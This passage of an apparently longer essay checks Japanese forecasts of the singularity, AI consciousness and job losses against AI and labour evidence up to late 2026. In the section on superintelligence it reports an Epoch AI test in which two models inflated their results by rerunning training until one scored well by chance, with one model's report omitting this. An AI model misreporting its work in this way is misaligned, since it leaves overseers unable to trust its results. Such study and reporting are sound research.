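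Two AI researchers gave more practical reasons for doubt in interviews that the think tank NIRA published in August 2015. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, a leading Japanese advocate of deep learning, described AI as a subsystem of human society, in which people set a goal and the AI finds a good way to reach it. Even if AI surpassed the human brain, he found it hard to imagine AI building AI, the step that drives the singularity. His doubt looks weaker now, because AI systems write much of the code that goes into their successors, although people still direct the work.

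Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics led a project to get a computer into the University of Tokyo. Her system had reached about the national average in mock examinations, and with a careful choice of subjects it had an 80% chance of admission to 80% of private universities. But she compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising data, and said it could not understand meaning. She did not believe that the machine would make better rational judgements than people, however high its scores rose. By 2025 OpenAI's o1 model could score above the pass mark for the University of Tokyo. People still dispute whether it understands the questions, but if Arai thought that a lack of understanding would keep scores low, she was wrong. Her warning that companies would have to choose between protecting clerical jobs and staying competitive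 has held up better.

The most ambitious critique came from Toru Nishigaki, an information scientist, in *AI Genron* (2018), or "The Principles of AI", which Katsuya Yamamoto of Yamaguchi University summarises in a detailed review. Nishigaki's main distinction is between autonomous and heteronomous systems. He argues that living things are autonomous because they change their own rules of behaviour, and the rules for changing them, in ways no outsider can fully observe, while machines follow rules from outside, however complicated those rules become. A machine that recognises a cat in a picture therefore doesn't have the concept of a cat. Nishigaki's example is yellowtail, which Japanese supermarkets sell as *hamachi* if it is farmed and as *buri* if it is wild, a distinction nobody can learn from the look of the fish.

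Nishigaki also finds a contradiction in Kurzweil's hope of reaching superhuman knowledge by copying the human brain, which is itself imperfect. He traces this hope to monotheism, with its creator god, its chosen people and its faith that correct reasoning leads to truth. He fears that companies will present their machines' output as an oracle and deny responsibility for the consequences.

Nishigaki's warning about responsibility does not depend on whether a singularity is possible. His case against the singularity is weaker. A copy of an imperfect brain could still far exceed the original if it ran a thousand times faster, or if a thousand copies worked together, and Matsuda's definition requires greater ability, not absolute knowledge. A language model can learn the difference between *hamachi* and *buri* from text. The religious origin of an idea does not make it false, and Matsuda justified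 his outlook with a Buddhist phrase, so he does not fit the link to monotheism well. Matsuda does not seem to have answered Nishigaki, but he had said on Nitō's panel that unconscious AI can bring about a singularity. If so, the difference between machines and living things would not prevent one. The two men did agree in part, since Nishigaki wanted computers to amplify human intelligence, which Matsuda regarded as the first stage of the process.

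### The race between nations

At the *WIRED* summit, Matsuda warned Japan that countries that achieved the singularity would gain immense power, while the others would fall to the level of developing nations, as countries that failed to industrialise once had. He estimated the ratio of research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at 100:10:1 and concluded that Japan was certain to lose if nothing changed. In 2017 he said that whichever nation monopolised general AI would dominate politics, economics and military affairs.

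Hiroguchi had used the same historical comparison in the special issue. He wrote that India let Britain get ahead in the industrial revolution and had trailed it for nearly 300 years. He argued that the singularity would be humanity's last revolution, so the losers would never get another chance. The comparison leaves out that Britain ruled India. Japan is a better example, and it suggests that a country that starts late can catch up. It began to industrialise about a century after Britain, with foreign machines and engineers, and was a major industrial power within two generations.

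The economist Tomohiro Inoue, who sat on the 2017 panel with Matsuda, gave an economic reason why a gap might widen. In his model of today's economy, growth settles at around 2% a year, but once machines can do nearly all the work, growth speeds up. A textbook equation shows how this can happen. Suppose that output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each machine produces. If a country invests a share *s* of its output and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

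sA − δ

With *s* at 25% and δ at 5%, the growth rate is 5% when A is 0.4 and 10% when A is 0.6. Better technology therefore raises the growth rate itself, and a country that adopts it late falls further behind every year. But the equation doesn't include who invented the machines, so a country that can buy them grows as fast as the one that designed them, apart from the price it pays. Matsuda's warning holds only if the leaders refuse to sell, charge a great deal or improve their AI too quickly for anyone to catch up.

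At the summit, Matsuda saw some hope for Japan. He pointed to Yamakawa's group for brain-like AI, Dwango's laboratory, a new national AI research centre and Saito's planned supercomputer, and asked young people in the audience to write the software. Matsuo was more confident. He told NIRA that Japan's AI society had about 3,000 members, compared with 5,000 in its international counterpart, and that language was not a handicap in work on algorithms. He said Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained engineers in deep learning. In the same collection, Masakazu Kobayashi of KDDI Research, a telecoms research institute, said that Japan had missed the start of deep learning in 2006. He feared that hastily founded institutes would waste public money, and thought it more urgent for individual researchers to broaden their outlook.

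Japan did not catch up. Dwango closed its laboratory in 2019, and the companies that lead the field today are American and Chinese. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and a little under $1 billion in Japan. That is more than 100 to 1, as in Matsuda's ratio, although private investment is not the same as research spending. Much of the Japanese money invested in AI went abroad, and by the end of 2025 SoftBank had put more than $30 billion into OpenAI.

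The predicted consequences have not followed so far. Japan remains a rich country, and no nation has a monopoly on AI. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched it in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download DeepSeek's model. Matsuda expected the company that won the race to be worth more than ¥100 trillion. Several technology companies have passed that value, but none has decisively won the race.

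Japan's slow adoption of AI may matter more than its failure to invent it. According to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Japan also depends on foreign digital services, such as cloud computing and online advertising, and in 2024 it paid about ¥6.7 trillion more for them than it earned from its own. That deficit is far from the poverty Matsuda predicted, but he was right about the direction.

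### An AI with a Japanese upbringing

In the 2014 paper, Matsuda also gave a cultural reason for building a Japanese AI. He argued that an AI would learn the same facts whoever built it, but that AI lacked a sense of beauty, emotions and values, for which there is no absolute standard. Children form their values by talking with their parents, so he thought it would matter who brought up a conscious AI. In his view, Westerners would give it Christian values and the Chinese would give it a belief in China's central place in the world, and either would put Japan at a disadvantage. He concluded that Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit".

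Language models absorb values from the people who make them. They first learn to predict huge amounts of text, much of it in English. Their makers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on written principles. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in more than a hundred countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. "Christian" is still a poor description of the models' values, since these countries are among the more secular in the world and the models' answers leaned towards tolerance and self-expression.

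Matsuda's expectation about China has some support too. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between Western and Chinese models, and between English and Chinese descriptions from the same model.

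Japan does not necessarily have to build its own model from nothing. When Tao's team told the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country would, the answers moved closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases. But Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that such instructions could produce stereotypes, and that simply translating a question did not reliably bring the answer closer to the views of people who speak the language. A more thorough method is to train an open model further, as researchers in Tokyo have done with Swallow, a series of Japanese models built partly on Meta's Llama. The government has moved towards Matsuda's position. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the economy ministry planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years to support a large domestic model.

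Building a Japanese model would not settle whose values it should have. Matsuda himself wrote that values differ between individuals as well as between nations, and an AI that represented the "Japanese spirit" could be as foreign to many people in Japan as one from California.

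## What AI systems and labour data show by December 2026

Some of Matsuda's forecasts are specific enough to check against events. They come from the book's title and chapter headings, the 2014 paper and the abstract of his 2015 CODE BLUE talk. The dates 2029 and 2045 are Kurzweil's, and Matsuda did not name the source of the forecast about half of all jobs.

| Forecast | Source | Date set | What would count as fulfilment | Standing in December 2026 |
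|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2014 paper | 2029 | Questioners cannot tell it from a person | Fulfilled in five-minute text chats |
| General AI | 2014 paper | 2029 | It does most intellectual work as reliably as a skilled person | Partly fulfilled |
| Conscious AI | 2014 paper | 2029 | No agreed test exists | Unknown |
| Singularity starting from Japan | 2015 abstract | 2020s | A Japanese project sets it off | No sign of it |
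| Singularity | Book title | 2045 | AI far exceeds humankind | Not reached, but AI speeds up AI research |
| Voice companion like the one in *Her* | 2014 paper | About 2029 | It learns about its user and behaves as if conscious | Largely fulfilled |
| Human-computer teams play the best chess | 2014 paper | Already true in 2014 | Teams beat computers that play alone | Out of date |
| Call-centre staff cut by half | Book, chapter 6 | None | Half the jobs disappear | Down 5.3% worldwide |
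| Traders and lawyers lose their jobs | Book, chapter 6 | None | Their numbers fall steeply | True of some traders, not of lawyers |
| Half of existing jobs disappear | 2014 paper, citing others | 2030s | Half the jobs of 2014 are gone | No sign in national totals |

### Human-level AI by 2029

The three parts of Matsuda's forecast for 2029 have not come true together. Machines passed the Turing test well before they could do everything a person can, and nobody knows whether they are conscious.

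For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, a questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided after five minutes which was the person. Over 1,023 games, questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, about as often as the real person. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, so the questioners were not just guessing.

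Both language models needed detailed instructions to achieve this. The researchers told them to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. With only a basic instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%.

The AI researcher Shota Imai had already counted Kurzweil's forecast as effectively fulfilled in 2024. An easier version of the test supports this date, since questioners that year who talked to one partner at a time took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Kurzweil agreed to a harder test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours, whereas the median game in the 2025 experiment had eight messages.

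The experiment also shows why passing the test does not establish that a machine is conscious, contrary to Matsuda's view. The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model, and being told to leave out full stops does not make a machine conscious. Some questioners judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they expected an AI to be polite. Most made small talk, and only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not measure intelligence directly. It is an even worse guide to consciousness, because language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, and so can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any.

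Some researchers look for signs of consciousness in how a system works instead of in its output. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that each of several scientific theories of human consciousness requires, such as a shared workspace through which specialised parts of the mind exchange information. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. But the theories disagree, so even if a machine had every feature on the list, it would still be uncertain whether it was conscious.

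General ability is easier to measure. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). OpenAI's Astra model has also solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to the August 2026 Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

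Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, but warned that the speed-up may not hold for tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

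How close this is to general AI depends partly on the definition. Tomohiro Inoue's slides for Japan's communications ministry, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, define it as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a personal computer. Epoch AI ran something close to a test of this on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two scored 65% on average. These models can do far more than Apple's Siri, Matsuda's example of current AI in 2014, but they still fall short of what an employer would expect of a worker.

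Simple arithmetic, though not a forecast, shows why 2029 still looks plausible. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The time horizon must double log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 times to grow from 27 hours to 2,000, which takes about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Models would then complete year-long tasks half the time by late 2028.

This extrapolation has the same weakness as the curves behind the book's date, because both depend on the growth rate holding and on the chart measuring the ability that matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that size in the starting point would move the date by only about four months. The growth rate matters far more, since a return to the seven-month doubling time METR gave in early 2025 would move the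 date to the middle of 2030.

The gap between tests and real work could matter just as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At a required success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed. That is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

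Short-term extrapolations have done well so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecaster's guess in early 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, close to METR's figure of 27. But a forecast that works for eleven months only weakly supports one that runs for two years, and it supports one that runs to 2045 even less.

### Superintelligence by 2045

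Good's intelligence explosion needs AI that can improve AI, and much of the evidence on whether it can comes from the companies that build it. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

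According to Axios, Anthropic says its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

In an outside check, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined measure of test results. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's process.) According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

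Even if AI caused the doubling in speed, an intelligence explosion would also require each improvement to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Otherwise, AI makes progress faster but doesn't keep accelerating it.

Epoch AI tested whether two leading models could make a discovery on their own, and both did poorly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent training method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent something as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

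Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Sol's report did not mention this. Newer models still failed to match the human method, although their training data probably included it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

These findings are compatible, because an agent can save researchers a great deal of time on tasks that they define and check, and still be unable to run a whole project. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The inflated reports are a particular obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because AIs that each built on their predecessor's false results would make little progress without people to check them.

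Several AI leaders nevertheless think the singularity has begun. In August 2026 Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk has said the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity.

Whether they are right depends on how the singularity is defined. Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which has already happened if METR is right about the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. A stricter definition, which has not been met, requires AI that improves itself with little human guidance. Matsuda's definition from the end of 2014 is stricter still, requiring an AI whose capacity exceeds that of all humans combined. Today's models are better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but worse than ordinary professionals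 at planning research, and Matsuda did not explain how to add such different abilities together.

His other condition, that history becomes unpredictable, is also hard to apply, because people were bad at predicting history long before computers. By the strict definition, then, the forecast is still open, with eighteen years left.

### People plus machines

Matsuda's model for a talking companion was Samantha, the voice-only AI that the hero of the film *Her* falls in love with. In the 2014 paper, he wrote that something like her would be quite possible in about fifteen years. He wrote that Samantha learns the hero's character from their conversations and behaves as if she were conscious, so a real version would not have to be conscious to fulfil his forecast.

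The technology arrived early. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that replied to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. Altman advertised it with a one-word post, "her". A year later, ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. People have fallen in love with such systems. In a 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media, nearly three-quarters of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

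Matsuda expected wearable computing to catch on sooner than it has. He called 2014 its first year and expected glasses or contact lenses to display a virtual secretary. Google stopped selling its Glass headset to the public in January 2015. Glasses with a built-in AI assistant have sold in the millions since then, but most people still talk to AI through a phone or a computer.

His chess example was already becoming outdated when he used it. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in a few hours and played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading program, without a loss. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs,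 nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

The same pattern appears outside chess. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better, partly because people do not always know when to trust it. This fits Matsuda's view of intelligence amplification as a stage on the way to independent AI, and suggests that the stage may be short for any task on which AI overtakes people. AI research is still at this stage, with people choosing the questions and catching the errors.

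### Jobs

A heading in Chapter 6 of the book says that call-centre staff will fall by half, but gives no date. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after more than a decade of growth. At the average pace since the peak, it would take over thirty years to halve, but the latest quarter showed the steepest drop so far.

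Employment trends differ between countries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes much more than call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg also reports rising call-centre employment overseas. These reports do not necessarily contradict Revelio, which found that the decline began in rich countries. American companies can move work to Manila while the worldwide total shrinks.

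Inoue argues that the useful question is how far employment in each occupation will fall, not whether the occupation will vanish. He points out that higher productivity makes a service cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. In the simplest case, AI multiplies each worker's output by A and the price falls in the same proportion. If a 1% price cut raises demand by ε%, employment changes by a factor of

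A^(ε − 1)

If AI doubles output per worker, employment falls by 29% when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5 and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5. To halve call-centre staff with ε at 0.5, AI would have to make each worker four times as productive. Few people would ring their bank much more often because the calls had become cheaper to answer, so ε is probably low for call centres, though it may be high for software.

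Matsuda's heading about traders and lawyers was right about traders but not about lawyers. Goldman Sachs had 600 people trading American shares at its New York headquarters in 2000 and two in 2017, but fairly ordinary trading programs caused much of that drop before the book came out. The number of registered attorneys in Japan grew from about 34,000 in 2013 to about 46,000 in 2024, and lawyers' employment in the United States also rose over that period.

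The forecast that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s resembles the Oxford study that alarmed the Japanese press. In that 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two". They estimated what machines would be technically able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. So far, total employment has risen. The number of people in work in Japan grew from about 63 million in 2013 to nearly 68 million in 2024, and American payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. At the end of 2025, unemployment was 2.6% in Japan and 4.4% in the United States.

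Such totals also reflect interest rates, trade and population size, so researchers isolate AI's effect by comparing jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it cannot. Revelio Labs did this for middle-income countries, where call-centre employment followed the same trend as other office work until the release of ChatGPT and then fell behind. This makes AI a likely cause, though other changes in the industry around the same time could have contributed.

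In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records to compare workers at the same companies. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole workforce that year and found no clear sign of disruption from AI. Both findings can be right because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

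There is less evidence for Japan. Inoue says companies there are hiring fewer middle-aged programmers, but he gives no figures. Japan's ageing population also makes any effect harder to see, because a company that automates office work can let its staff shrink as people retire, without anyone becoming unemployed.
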